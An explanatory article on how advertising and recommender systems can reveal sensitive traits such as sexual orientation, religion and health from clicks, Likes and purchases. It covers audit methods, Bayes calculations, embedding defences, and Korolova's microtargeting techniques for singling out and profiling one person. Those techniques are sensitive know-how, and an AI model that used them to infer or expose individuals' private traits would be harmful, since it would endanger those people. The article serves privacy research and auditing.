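# How click-driven advertising systems reveal sensitive personal attributes, and how local and global differential privacy protect against it

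## How an advertising system learns from clicks, and who sees what

Websites and apps that depend on advertising rarely show everyone the same ad. The company that runs the site or app, called the platform, estimates which ad each person is most likely to click and shows them that one. It records whether each person clicked, liked or ignored what they saw, and uses this click feedback to improve its estimates.

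A person's clicks can also point to a sensitive attribute, a trait they may want to keep private, because people of different ages, religions or states of health tend to click on different things. Estimating such a trait from other data, when the person has not disclosed it, is called attribute inference. *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy* (Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann, 2017) cites earlier research, including a study of Facebook Likes, that predicted age, sexual orientation, religion and political affiliation from the kind of feedback advertising systems hold. The paper's remedy is differential privacy, which adds measured random noise either to what the platform releases or to what it receives.

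### One round

*Making Sense of Private Advertising* (Hogan, Chator and colleagues, 2025) describes an advertiser, the company paying for the ads, that sells meal kits to busy people. It registers two ads, one showing a family with children and one without. When a person later opens a web page, the page requests an ad and sends data about the site and an identifier for the person. A targeting model and an auction determine which ad appears, and the person either clicks it or doesn't. The same person may later subscribe to a meal kit, probably on another site. The ad network credits that purchase, called a conversion, to the ad it infers was responsible, often the last one the person saw. It then sends the advertiser a conversion count for each ad, and the advertiser spends more on the one that did better.

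Click feedback matters most in the auction. According to Meta's *Bidding overview*, the auction on Facebook weighs an advertiser's bid together with the probability of the result the advertiser wants. An advertiser who asks for app installs reaches people who are more likely to install apps. The platform has to estimate this probability, mainly from past behaviour.

In *LLaTTE* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, describes how it makes that estimate. The model takes in data about the person, the ad, the person's past interactions with the ad, and the context, such as the time and the device. It estimates the probability of a click and of a conversion, which Meta uses to rank ads and set auction prices. Much of the data about the person is a dated list of past actions, each with its type and the item involved. In the experiments, these lists ran from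 500 to 5,000 actions per person, and a typical training run used 30 billion examples from live traffic.

Processing thousands of a person's actions takes too long while a page loads, so Meta splits the work between two models. According to Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026), a large model processes each person's history in advance and compresses it into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the person. A smaller model later combines this summary with recent activity and the candidate ads. Meta deliberately keeps information about particular ads out of the first stage, so the summary is a general description of the person that helps predict their response even to ads that do not exist yet. That generality is also a reason to worry about what else someone could predict from it.

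In the last step of the round, the platform updates its model. Meta continuously trains its largest advertising model, GEM, on new data about how people engage with ordinary posts as well as ads (Meta, 2025). A click today can change the ads that person sees tomorrow and, very slightly, the ads shown to people with similar histories. Meta also notes that clicks and conversions are very rare among the billions of daily interactions, which helps explain why platforms keep long records.

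### The loop as a bandit problem

Theorists usually study a simplified version of this loop, in which a bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and observes only that option's result, to learn which is best. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. In advertising, each ad is an arm. The reward is 1 if the person clicks the ad and 0 otherwise, and the platform never finds out whether the same person would have clicked a different ad.

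The standard measure of failure is regret: the reward lost by not having picked the best arm from the start. If arm *a* falls short of the best arm by Δₐ clicks per showing, and the algorithm shows it Nₐ(T) times in T rounds, then

Regret(T) = Σₐ Δₐ · E[Nₐ(T)],

where E denotes the average over chance. Suppose the best ad earns 3 clicks per 100 showings and another earns 2. Each showing of the weaker ad costs 0.01 of a click, so 5,000 such showings cost 50 clicks.

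Some of that loss is unavoidable, because the platform has to show an ad to find out how good it is. In *Optimizing Online Advertising with Multi-Armed Bandits*, Soboleva, Pudovikov and colleagues (2025) describe how new ads rank low because they have no clicks, which then keeps them from getting any. Their algorithm adds a bonus to each ad's estimated click rate that shrinks as the ad is shown more. Another common method, Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible click rates for each ad, draws one at random from each range, and favours the ad with the highest draw. An untried ad has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest draw. In *Exploratory Creative Pre-Ranking*, Han, Moparthi and colleagues (2026) use Thompson sampling to shortlist versions of an ad on the gaming platform Roblox, where the method now runs in production.

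Gajane and colleagues distinguish the reward, which is what the person thought of the ad, from the feedback, which is what the platform receives. The simplest bandit model treats the two as the same. A click is a safe sign of interest, but a missing click may mean that the person disliked the ad or that the network dropped a packet. Privacy noise deliberately creates the same kind of difference between reward and feedback, so an algorithm that can learn despite this difference can also learn from noisy clicks.

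To personalise ads, the platform also needs context, which is what it knows about the person and the page when it picks an ad. In the notation of *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026), in each round *t* of a contextual bandit, the algorithm observes the context Xₜ, chooses an action Aₜ by a rule that depends on everything seen so far, and receives a reward Yₜ.

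Context also makes the records personal. A bandit without context needs only two running totals per ad, showings and clicks, and the platform could discard the identity of the person who clicked as soon as it had counted the click. A contextual bandit has to learn how clicks vary between kinds of people, so it needs a description of the person along with each click. These descriptions vary in detail. The Roblox shortlist uses counters for audience segments, defined by attributes such as location, and leaves prediction for individuals to a later stage. Meta uses lists of thousands of actions per person. A designer who wants to hold less data can start by asking how detailed the context needs to be.

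The bandit picture simplifies real advertising systems. Gajane and colleagues say in a footnote that their description of such a system is an illustration, not their view of how real ones work. In that description the algorithm outputs its chosen ads to the advertisers, whereas in practice the ads go to people's screens and the advertisers get counts. The bandit picture also leaves out pricing. *Auctions Meet Bandits* (Rashid, Rafieian and Ghili, 2025) studies an Asian app store that runs Thompson sampling inside an auction where the runner-up's score sets the winner's price. The store has to assume an install rate for a new ad before it has any data. An assumed rate of 0.002 matched ads to searches most efficiently, but a rate of 0.1 brought in about 32% more revenue, mostly because overrated newcomers pushed up the price that established winners paid. Meta's ranking model also differs from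 the bandit picture, since it is a predictor fitted to logged behaviour. The simplification still keeps what matters for privacy, which is that the system takes in personal behaviour and outputs a choice that depends on it.

### Three observers

How private such a system is depends on who is observing it. The platform sees the most: the user's identifier and history, every ad shown, and every click.

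Advertisers see summaries of results, which can be detailed. Meta's *Insights API Breakdowns* lists the ways an advertiser can split results, including by age range, gender, country, region, hour and device, with limits on some combinations. Meta's sample report for developers splits one campaign's clicks for a week into 7,346 from women, 3,788 from men and 79 from people of unknown gender. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a wider gap between the data the platform uses and the data advertisers see. OpenAI matches ads to the topic of a conversation, past chats and past interactions with ads, while advertisers receive only aggregate figures such as views and clicks.

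Advertisers have other sources besides aggregate reports. A person who clicks an ad usually lands on the advertiser's own website. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, explains that they can attach tracking tags to their links, which stay on the link after a click. The tag identifies the campaign, not the person. But if the visitor then orders something, they give a name and address, and the advertiser can connect a named customer with the ad they clicked and the audience it was aimed at.

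The third observer is an onlooker who sees the ads on another person's screen but has no access to the platform's data. This might be a relative sharing a tablet, or the maker of a browser extension that has permission to read web pages. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) considered the case of the browser extension and inferred traits such as party preference from the ads that 891 Australian Facebook users saw.

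### What one click gives away

Any claim that an observer can infer a trait should be compared against the base rate, which is the share of the population with the trait. If 4% of people belong to a group, then before considering any evidence about a particular person, the chance that they belong is 4%. Guessing "not a member" for everyone is correct 96% of the time but reveals nothing about any individual. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure for rare traits, and researchers often report the AUC instead. This is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random person with the trait than to a random person without it, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking.

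In a hypothetical example, a platform shows one ad to 10,000 people, 4% of whom belong to a sensitive group. Members of the group click 30% of the time, and everyone else clicks 2% of the time.

| | People | Expected clicks | Expected non-clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 400 | 120 | 280 |
| Others | 9,600 | 192 | 9,408 |
| Total | 10,000 | 312 | 9,688 |

Of the 312 people who clicked, 120 are members. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer from the rates alone:

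P(member | click) = (0.04 × 0.30) / (0.04 × 0.30 + 0.96 × 0.02) = 0.012 / 0.0312 ≈ 0.38.

One click raises the probability of membership from 4% to about 38%, although nobody stated the trait. An observer who treated all 312 people who clicked as members would still be wrong about 192 of them, and those people could suffer for a trait they do not have. Not clicking is weak evidence against membership, lowering the probability from 4% to about 2.9%.

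As a score for ranking people, this single click has an AUC of 0.64. In 29.4% of random pairs of a member and a non-member, only the member clicked. Another 69.2% of pairs tie, and counting half of them brings the total to 64%. The AUC is modest because most members never clicked, but the inferred probability of membership changes a lot for the 120 who did. The AUC also ignores the base rate, so judging an inference also requires the probability of membership after a click. If only 0.4% of people belonged to the group and the click rates stayed the same, the AUC would still be 0.64, but that probability would be less than 6%.

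To make this calculation deliberately, an observer needs the click rates of members and non-members, perhaps from people who have disclosed the trait. The platform's algorithm can act on the pattern without any record that the group exists. Suppose the platform also has a second ad, which everyone clicks 5% of the time, and that people's tastes stay the same. If the platform showed the first ad again, the people who clicked it before would click about 12.8% of the time, and the others about 2.8%. An algorithm that maximises clicks will therefore show the first ad again to the 312 who clicked it and the second ad to everybody else, which sorts people partly by a sensitive trait that the algorithm never represents. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, warns in *AdTech 3.0* (2026) that advertising systems may infer information that a person has not explicitly provided.

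The sorting also changes what the other observers can learn. In the first round everyone saw the same ad, so an onlooker who saw it on someone's screen learned nothing about that person. In the second round only the 312 see it, so an onlooker who knows how the platform chose them can infer a 38% probability of membership, just as the platform can.

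## Measuring what a platform can infer from clicks and likes

In the example of one ad and 10,000 people, the observer already knew how often members and non-members of the sensitive group click. A real platform must learn such differences from data on thousands of items, most of which reveal little about any trait. To measure how well a platform could do this, an auditor gathers behavioural records from people who agree to disclose the trait, trains a model on some of those people's records, and checks its predictions about the others.

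Later audits still borrow the design of *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013), which used Facebook Likes. Users click a Like button to show approval, for example on the page of a band, a brand or a restaurant.

### How to run the audit

An audit starts with trait labels from people who consent to share them. Kosinski and colleagues collected Likes and profiles from 58,466 volunteers in the United States through the Facebook app myPersonality. They took age, gender, religion and politics from the profiles, and smoking, drinking and drug use from surveys. They labelled a man gay if his profile listed only men under "Interested in", which was true of 4.3% of the men.

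Inaccurate labels can lead researchers to underestimate what data reveal. Berke, Pentland and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories*, tried to predict diabetes from what 4,248 consenting customers had bought. Their survey asked whether anyone in the household had diabetes, so some people without diabetes were labeled as having it. The model's AUC was 0.61. When the researchers kept only people who lived alone and did not share their account, it rose to 0.82.

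The next step is to arrange the behaviour in a matrix with one row per person and one column per item. Kosinski and colleagues' matrix had 55,814 columns, one for each Like. A cell held 1 if the person had liked the item and 0 otherwise. About 10 million cells, or 0.3% of the total, held a 1.

A model with that many inputs would find coincidences, especially for traits with fewer than a thousand labelled people. The researchers therefore compressed the matrix with singular value decomposition, which approximates a matrix M as

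M ≈ U Σ Vᵀ.

Each column of V is a pattern of Likes that tend to occur together, Σ gives the weight of each pattern, and each row of U shows how strongly one person fits each pattern. The researchers kept 100 patterns for most traits and 30 for traits with few labels. This gives a short list of numbers for each person, much like the embeddings Meta computes from people's histories.

Compression needs no trait labels, so a platform can learn the patterns from all its users and use labels only in the next step. For *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) had income figures for only 2,623 people, so they learned the patterns from a much larger set of Facebook users.

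The auditor then trains a model to predict the trait from the compressed record. For a yes-or-no trait, Kosinski and colleagues used logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁C₁ + … + βₖCₖ,

where p is the estimated probability of the trait, C₁ to Cₖ are the person's k numbers, and training sets α and the β's. For age and other numerical traits they used ordinary linear regression.

The model has to be tested on people whose data was not used to train it. As Matz and colleagues point out, a model with tens of thousands of inputs can fit its training data almost perfectly and still predict poorly for anyone else. Both teams used ten-fold cross-validation. They split the volunteers into ten groups, trained the model on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every group had served as the test group.

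Manually checking predictions is a poor substitute for comparing them with labels that users have disclosed. *Gender and Interest Targeting for Sponsored Post Advertising at Tumblr* (2016) describes how the blogging platform predicted users' gender to target ads. Editors checked 1,007 of the predictions by visiting users' profiles, and judged 573 correct and 9 incorrect. They could not tell for the other 425. Excluding those users would give an accuracy of 98%, but their gender may well also be the hardest for the model to predict.

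Finally, the auditor reports the AUC together with the base rate.

### What Likes revealed

Kosinski and colleagues obtained these results:

| Groups compared | AUC | Make-up of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| African American and Caucasian | 0.95 | 14% and 73% |
| Men and women | 0.93 | 62% women |
| Gay and heterosexual men | 0.88 | 4.3% of men gay |
| Democrats and Republicans | 0.85 | 65% liberal |
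| Christians and Muslims | 0.82 | 90% Christian |
| Lesbian and heterosexual women | 0.75 | 2.4% of women lesbian |
| Parents together or separated before the user was 21 | 0.60 | 56% together |

The correlation between predicted and actual age was 0.75. Ages in the sample had a standard deviation of 10 years, so this correlation implies a typical error of six or seven years.

For most people, the model had to rely on popular pages that were only slightly informative, such as "Britney Spears" or "Desperate Housewives". Some Likes come close to announcing the trait, but fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked explicitly gay groups such as "Being Gay".

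Weak clues can add up quickly. Suppose 4% of people belong to a group, and members are 1.5 times as likely as others to like each of ten popular pages. One of these Likes raises the probability of membership from 4% to about 6%. If the Likes are independent among members and among non-members, all ten together raise it to about 71%. In practice, people who like one such page often like the others for the same reason, so each additional Like adds less information. Even so, a platform may be able to infer the trait of a person who avoids every page about it.

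To test how accuracy depends on the number of Likes, the researchers took 500 users with at least 300 Likes each and gave the model random subsets of those Likes. Even with one Like, the model predicted gender, age and the personality trait openness better than chance. Accuracy rose with more Likes, but each additional Like helped less.

Berke and colleagues found that the gains from adding product categories level off sooner for some traits than for others. With a random 1% of their 1,619 categories, they could predict gender with an AUC above 0.6, and with 15% the AUC passed 0.8. For race, diabetes and being 55 or older, accuracy was still rising when they had used every category. A company with more data than the auditor could probably predict those traits better, so an audit on a small sample gives a lower bound on what the company can infer.

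### What "88%" means

The abstract of the Likes study reports that the model "correctly discriminates between homosexual and heterosexual men in 88% of cases". This figure is easily mistaken for the percentage of men the model classifies correctly. Even specialist papers can be imprecise about this. *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems* (Roy, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the study as predicting traits with "85-95% accuracy".

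The 88% is an AUC (area under the ROC curve), so a "case" is a pair of men, one gay and one heterosexual, and the model gives the gay man the higher score in 88% of such pairs. A real platform instead has a long list of men, about 4% of whom are gay, and must choose the score above which it classifies a man as gay.

How many mistakes follow depends on the cut-off and on how the scores are spread. Assume that both groups' scores follow normal distributions with equal variance. An AUC of 0.88 then puts the two averages √2 · Φ⁻¹(0.88) ≈ 1.66 standard deviations apart, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A cut-off that catches 80% of gay men lies 0.84 standard deviations below their average, which is 0.82 above the average for heterosexual men. About 20.6% of heterosexual men score higher than that. Among 1,000 men the result is:

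| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay | 34 | 9 | 43 |
| Heterosexual | 197 | 760 | 957 |

Only about 15% of the flagged men are gay. The classifier labels 79% of the 1,000 men correctly, whereas labelling all of them heterosexual would be correct for 96%.

A stricter cut-off makes a flag more reliable but misses more people. If the platform wrongly flags only 1% of heterosexual men, it flags about 11 gay men and 10 heterosexual men and misses the other 32 gay men. An advertiser may accept the looser cut-off, since the flagged audience contains gay men at more than three times the ordinary rate, but someone deciding how to treat an individual would usually be wrong to rely on the looser cut-off.

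An unreliable inference can still do harm. The 197 heterosexual men face the consequences of the label, and they may never learn of it or get a chance to dispute it. Kosinski and colleagues give the example of a US retailer that predicted customers' pregnancies from their shopping and sent them offers. Vouchers for maternity clothes could put an unmarried woman in danger from her family, whether or not she is pregnant. Where people persecute a minority, a list like the one in the table endangers everyone on it.

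The volunteers had all disclosed their orientation on their profiles. Men who conceal theirs may like different pages, so the audit cannot show how well the model would work for them.

### From Likes to ad clicks

The AUCs above are for likes and do not estimate what ad clicks reveal. Users can like almost any page they come across, but they can click only the ads a platform shows them. A record of ad clicks therefore reflects both people's tastes and the platform's earlier guesses about them. If a platform already shows cosmetics ads mostly to women, clicks on those ads will predict gender partly because few men had the chance to click.

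Clicks are also scarcer than Likes. The median user in the Likes study had 68 Likes. At 3 clicks per 100 ads shown, a person would have to see more than 2,200 ads to make 68 clicks.

An ad platform can also learn from the ads people saw and ignored. *Soft Frequency Capping for Improved Ad Click Prediction in Yahoo Gemini Native* (2023) reports that click rates fall as people see the same campaign repeatedly. After five views, the drop was more than twice as large among people aged 50 to 60 as among those aged 20 to 30. The point at which someone stops responding to an ad is thus a weak clue to their age, but a matrix that records only clicks does not include it.

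An audit of ad clicks should distinguish users who saw an ad and did not click from users who never saw it. If possible, it should also include some ads that the platform showed at random, so that the auditor can separate users' tastes from the effects of earlier targeting. I expect clicks alone to predict most traits less well than Likes do, but few large platforms have only click data.

### Other kinds of record

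*What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* (Hinds and Joinson, 2018) reviews 327 studies covering 14 attributes. Of these studies, 241 predicted gender and 157 predicted age, but only 9 looked at health, 8 at religion and 7 at sexual orientation. The gender count includes 105 papers from one series of workshops in which teams competed on shared datasets. Most of the work on social media and gender also used people's language, not their clicks. The review leaves little doubt that behaviour can reveal traits, but it offers the least evidence for the most sensitive ones.

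Purchases can be as revealing as Likes. Berke and colleagues recorded only whether a person had ever bought anything in each category, and obtained AUCs of 0.91 for identifying women, 0.87 for people aged 55 or older and 0.81 for Black customers. Some purchases reveal a trait directly, as containers for used needles do for diabetes. The signal for race and age came from many products that each revealed a little.

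Income was harder to predict. Participants in Matz and colleagues' study had 822 Likes each on average, far more than in the 2013 study, yet the correlation between their actual income and the income predicted from Likes was only 0.27, which explains about 7% of the variation. Education alone did slightly better, at 0.30, and Likes added almost nothing to a prediction based on age, gender, ethnicity, education, industry and postcode. Traits are therefore not all equally exposed, and a long history of Likes does not always make a prediction accurate.

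### Recommender systems and the defences tried

Like systems that choose ads, those that recommend films or music learn from feedback and often summarise each user in an embedding. Outside researchers can obtain data more easily from recommendation systems than from ad systems.

Roy and colleagues inferred gender from film ratings, with an AUC of 0.86 on MovieLens, a set of a million ratings from 6,040 people, and 0.81 on a sparser set from Yahoo. On MovieLens, one of their models found 75% of the women (its recall), and 61% of the people it classified as women were women (its precision). The paper names men as the group to be found, but with 72% men in the data, these two figures are possible only if the group is women.

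An attacker may be able to infer these attributes from a system's recommendations, without seeing the ratings. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) does this on MovieLens and reports accuracies of 76% for gender, 47% for age group and 21% for occupation. The gender figure is less impressive than it looks, because guessing "man" for everyone in the full dataset would be right 72% of the time. *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2026) also uses lists of recommended films, and tests whether altering the lists before anyone sees them can hinder the attack.

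Most defences target the embeddings. *RAID* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compares four such defences on four datasets. The attacker has the embeddings of all users and the traits of 80% of them, and tries to predict the traits of the other 20%. Its score is balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates in each group, so random guessing between two groups would score about 50%. Without a defence, the attacker scored between 70% and 75% for gender on MovieLens.

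One defence adds random noise to the finished embeddings, aiming for differential privacy. Attribute unlearning adjusts a finished model so that the embeddings of different groups, such as men and women, look alike. Adversarial training trains the recommender against a simulated attacker. RAID, the team's own method, pulls the groups' embeddings towards a common distribution during training. The table gives average relative reductions. Recommendation quality is measured by how near the top of the list the system places an item the user chose.

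| Defence | Drop in attacker's balanced accuracy | Drop in recommendation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on embeddings | 19% | 59% |
| Attribute unlearning | 22% | 9% |
| Adversarial training | 13% | 15% |
| RAID | 29% | 6% |

Some failures don't show up in these averages. On one music dataset, adversarial training raised the attacker's score for gender from 72% to 98%. RAID reduced the attacker to chance on MovieLens gender, but on the same music dataset the attacker still scored 64% for gender against one model. Noise performed poorly here, but that doesn't show how much differential privacy reduces performance in general, which depends on how much noise the designer adds and where.

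Federated learning keeps people's histories on their devices and sends out only updates to the model. According to *FedAU2* (2025), this does not prevent attribute inference, because the model still encodes traits in the embeddings. Deleting the trait from the training data does not help either. *LEGO* (2025) points out that the trait was usually never in that data and that the model learns it from behaviour, so even retraining from scratch would bring it back.

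These defences can all protect people against someone who obtains the embeddings, but not against an advertising platform that keeps the raw clicks, because the platform can always train a new model on them.

### Inference without training labels

Until recently, inferring a trait required data from many people who had disclosed it. A language model can guess the trait directly from one person's history because it learned associations between behaviour and traits from its training text. An auditor then needs to know people's actual traits only to check the guesses.

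Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested how well a model could infer personal traits from the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated their demographic traits, then asked an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to guess each person's age group, gender and country. They measured its performance by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The model scored 0.86 for country, compared with 0.26 for always guessing the most common answer, 0.76 for gender (compared with 0.52) and 0.51 for age group (compared with 0.23). Stronger models may infer more. For most people whose gender or country the model got right, the first 5 or 10% of their history was enough.

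For 212 of the Indian users, the researchers also had Google and YouTube histories. Google searches gave the best score for gender (0.90), YouTube searches for religion (0.83), and ChatGPT conversations for voting preference (0.52). The base rate again makes the gender score less impressive, since 174 of the 212 users were men and answering "man" every time would score 0.74.

The mistakes followed stereotypes. In the four-country group, the model recognised 89% of the men but only half of the women, often because it took technical questions as a sign that the person was a man. It also placed many Nigerians and Pakistanis in the United States or Britain and did not correctly identify any of the 59 people aged 45 or over. These differences are not visible in an overall score, so an audit should report errors for each group. Every system that relies on the same associations may misread the same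 people.

### What Facebook recorded about its users

*Unveiling and Quantifying Facebook Exploitation of Sensitive Personal Data for Advertising Purposes* (González Cabañas, Cuevas and Cuevas, 2018) measured the interests Facebook had actually assigned to users, whereas audits measure what a platform could infer. Facebook based these interests, called ad preferences, on each user's activity on Facebook and on other sites it tracked. One of the researchers, who had never stated his sexual orientation on Facebook, found "Homosexuality" among his ad preferences.

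The team collected 126,192 different interests from 4,577 people who had installed its browser extension. It used software to pick out 4,452 that might be sensitive, and five privacy researchers voted on each. A majority judged 2,092 of them to relate to politics, religion, health, sexuality or ethnicity. The team then used Facebook's tool for advertisers to look up how many people in the European Union had at least one of the 500 most common of these interests.

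In January 2018, Facebook had assigned at least one potentially sensitive interest to 73% of its EU users, or 40% of EU citizens. The share depends on which interests count as sensitive. It was 43% of users when counting only 20 interests that an expert at Spain's data protection agency had confirmed as sensitive. Both figures date from before the EU's current data protection law took effect, so they do not describe Facebook today.

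Facebook also gave a reason for each interest it assigned, and these reasons are the most direct evidence here about ad clicks. Among the extension's EU users, 81% of the sensitive assignments came from Likes and 16% from clicks on ads. Users had added 0.03% themselves.

The 73% is the share of users to whom Facebook had assigned a potentially sensitive label. The study did not test how often these labels matched users' actual traits, and someone interested in Islam or homosexuality is not necessarily Muslim or gay. Advertisers could still choose their audiences by these labels.

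## Measuring what advertisers and onlookers can infer

Advertisers and onlookers do not have the platform's records, so an auditor measuring what they could infer can use only the reports or ads they see.

Auditors can measure what advertisers and onlookers can infer, without prying into strangers' lives, by using synthetic accounts and the accounts of consenting volunteers. The auditor chooses the traits of a synthetic account and so knows them. Comparing two accounts that differ in one trait shows how that trait affects the ads, and comparing two identical accounts shows how much the ads vary by chance. But synthetic accounts have no real person's history behind them, so they can't show whether the system leaks hidden traits. Testing for such leaks requires volunteers, who can confirm or correct what the audit inferred.

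### Who saw an ad

In 2010, Facebook let advertisers target an ad by combining criteria such as sex, age, college, workplace and interests. It reported, almost in real time, how many different people had seen the ad and how many had clicked it. *Privacy Violations Using Microtargeted Ads* (Korolova, 2011) showed that advertisers could learn a good deal about those people from the counts alone, although Facebook had promised that advertisers would learn nothing personal.

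Her first method was inference from impressions, an impression being one showing of an ad. It requires enough background knowledge, A, to single out one person, such as where she works and where she studied. Suppose the hidden trait has k possible values, f₁ to fₖ. The advertiser runs k identical ads and aims ad number i at people who satisfy

A and fᵢ.

If only one of the ads records any impressions, the person has the value that ad targets. She does not have to click the ad or even notice it.

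Korolova tried this on a friend who had made her birthday visible only to herself. The friend was the only person at her workplace from her college. For a few cents, Korolova ran five ads aimed at women with that workplace and college, one for each age from 33 to 37. Only the ad for 35-year-olds received impressions, and the friend was 35.

In the second case, Korolova correctly inferred the sexual orientation of a woman who was not her Facebook friend and who let only friends see that she was interested in women. This time Korolova singled the person out by sex, age, location and an obscure public interest. Both leaks happened because Facebook matched ads against everything in a profile, including entries that the advertiser had no right to see.

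Two successes with two people prove that the leak existed, but they don't show how often the method would work. Seeing an ad is stronger evidence than not seeing one, since an ad may fail to appear because the person did not log in or another advertiser bid more. Korolova ran more than 30 campaigns for less than $10 in total, partly to learn how the system behaved.

She wrote that an advertiser could use the same method to infer someone's relationship status, religion, politics, exact birthday, and the times of day when they use Facebook, but she did not test this. She also conjectured, without a rigorous study, that an advertiser could single out almost anyone. Later evidence from LinkedIn supports this conjecture. According to *Analysis and implementation of nanotargeting on LinkedIn based on publicly available non-PII* (2023), a few public details were enough to aim an ad at any one of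 hundreds of millions of users, until LinkedIn changed its system in November 2023.

Korolova's ethical rules were looser than an auditor should adopt. Some experiments used fake accounts or had the person's consent. Others targeted Facebook employees who worked on advertising, or inferred information that she did not plan to store, disclose or use. An auditor should get consent even when they plan to discard what they infer.

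### Who clicked an ad

Korolova's second method, inference from clicks, can reveal facts that a person never gave Facebook. The advertiser again targets one person, this time with an ad on a topic that would interest them only if it applied to them. Her example is an ad for confidential marriage counselling, aimed at one colleague. The colleague cannot tell whether everyone on Facebook sees the ad or only they do.

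She did not run that ad or any on the other topics she mentioned, including drug abuse, gambling and pregnancy. For ethical reasons, she used her real ads to ask one person whether he was hiring and another whether they would like to attend a themed event. The experiments therefore confirm that an advertiser could attribute a click to a known individual, but they do not measure how well a click predicts a troubled marriage. People also click out of curiosity or by mistake, so the strength of the evidence depends on how often people with the trait click compared with people without it.

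An ad can reveal something sensitive about a person even when its topic is neutral. Guha, Cheng and Francis studied how Google and Facebook use profile information to choose ads in *Challenges in Measuring Online Advertising Systems* (2010). According to ABA Journal's *Can Gay Users Unintentionally Out Themselves to Facebook Advertisers?*, they set up six test profiles that matched in age and location but differed in sexual preference. Facebook showed 66 ads only to the gay men's profiles, and half of these ads did not contain the word "gay". One of those was for a nursing degree, according to the research institute MPI-SWS.

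A man who clicked such an ad could not tell that the advertiser had aimed it at gay men. The researchers warned, in a passage that Fox News quoted, that the advertiser would receive something to recognise him by: a cookie, an IP address, or an email address if he signed up. Hiding his orientation on his profile did not prevent this. The researchers were unsure whether any advertiser kept such records, and six profiles are too few to establish that no heterosexual man saw the same ads.

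If a neutral ad appeals equally to everyone who sees it, the click itself adds no evidence, and what remains is the evidence from being in the audience:

P(member | click) = share of members in the audience.

That share may be close to 100% when the platform selects people by what they state in their profiles. It can be far lower when the platform relies on its own guesses, and was about 15% for the looser cut-off applied to the Likes model.

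As Chen and colleagues note, in 2022 Meta removed options for targeting ads by sexual orientation, religious practices, health causes and political beliefs. Francis (2010), in *You're a single white male, age 20 to 30, living in Boston*, had proposed a broader change, that advertisers target interests instead of demographic groups. This would stop advertisers from requesting an audience of gay men but would not prevent the inference of sensitive traits, because interests correlate with them.

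An advertiser can infer more from repeated clicks than from a single click. In the example of 10,000 people, 312 clicked the first ad, and 120 of them (38%) belong to the sensitive group. Suppose the advertiser can recognise these 312 people and shows them the ad again. If each click depends only on membership, about 36 of the 120 members and about 4 of the 192 others click again. The advertiser now has a list of about 40 people, 90% of whom belong to the group.

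### Why a minimum audience is not enough

Korolova reported her findings to Facebook on 13 July 2010, and a week later Facebook added a check. If the estimated audience was smaller than about 20 people, the system suggested a broader one. She praised the quick response but thought an attacker could still get around the check in two ways, neither of which she tested. The attacker could enlarge the audience with fake accounts, whose impressions and clicks the attacker would recognise. Or the attacker could target a slightly larger group with an ad that would appeal to only one person in it, such as one containing that person's name.

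The first objection applies to any rule that considers only the size of an audience. If an audience has n people and the advertiser knows how n − 1 of them behaved, it can subtract their share from the total to learn what the last person did. This works whether n is 20 or 1,000, though the larger audience takes more work.

Korolova preferred a different way to prevent inference from impressions, which was to match ads only against information that people have made public. Advertisers would then learn nothing from a person's presence in the audience that they could not look up. She expected this to make targeting less precise and to give Facebook a reason to push people towards public profiles. She knew of no complete defence against inference from clicks, and concluded that the safest course was not to click ads.

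The minimum was still 20 when Faizullabhoy and Korolova tested the system again in 2018 for *Facebook's Advertising Platform*. Their most serious finding was that Audience Insights, a tool for describing the people in an audience, also worked on an audience of one. Someone who knew a person's email address or phone number could learn, without running an ad, whether that person fell into any of more than 2,000 categories, including income, home value and frequency of travel. Some of these categories were Facebook's own guesses, so the tool gave advertisers the kind of inference that otherwise only the platform can make.

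Faizullabhoy and Korolova tested this on consenting friends, some of whom first unfriended them on Facebook so that the connection would not help the test. They compared the results with what the friends told them or what they already knew. They describe the results as highly accurate, with ages correct to within a year, but do not give the number of friends or an error rate. The tool did withhold sexual orientation and life events for small audiences, so Facebook had evidently considered the problem for some categories.

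Facebook extended the 20-person minimum to Audience Insights and paid a $2,000 reward. It was less concerned about the other two findings. One confirmed the weakness Korolova had predicted, that an ad could still reach a single person if the other accounts in the audience were inactive, fake or using ad blockers. Facebook replied, "This is working as designed." The other was that location settings could confine an ad to an area a few hundred feet wide. Facebook closed that report without a fix.

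LinkedIn then required at least 300 people in an audience built from uploaded contact details, Twitter 500 and Google 1,000. Faizullabhoy and Korolova recommended that Facebook set its minimum between 500 and 1,000 and restrict which accounts count toward it. Twitter already excluded accounts it considered spam.

Their work also shows the limits of synthetic accounts. Facebook's rules allowed outside researchers to experiment only on blank test accounts. An auditor who followed those rules could not have found the leak in Audience Insights, because a blank account has no income or home value to reveal.

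### When the platform names the people who respond

In these cases the advertiser received counts and had to work out whom they described. But social media ads often have a comment box and a Like button, and the platform may show the advertiser who used them. In *Reckless Designs and Broken Promises*, Kieserman, Andreou and colleagues (2026) tested this with ads aimed at all adults in the United States.

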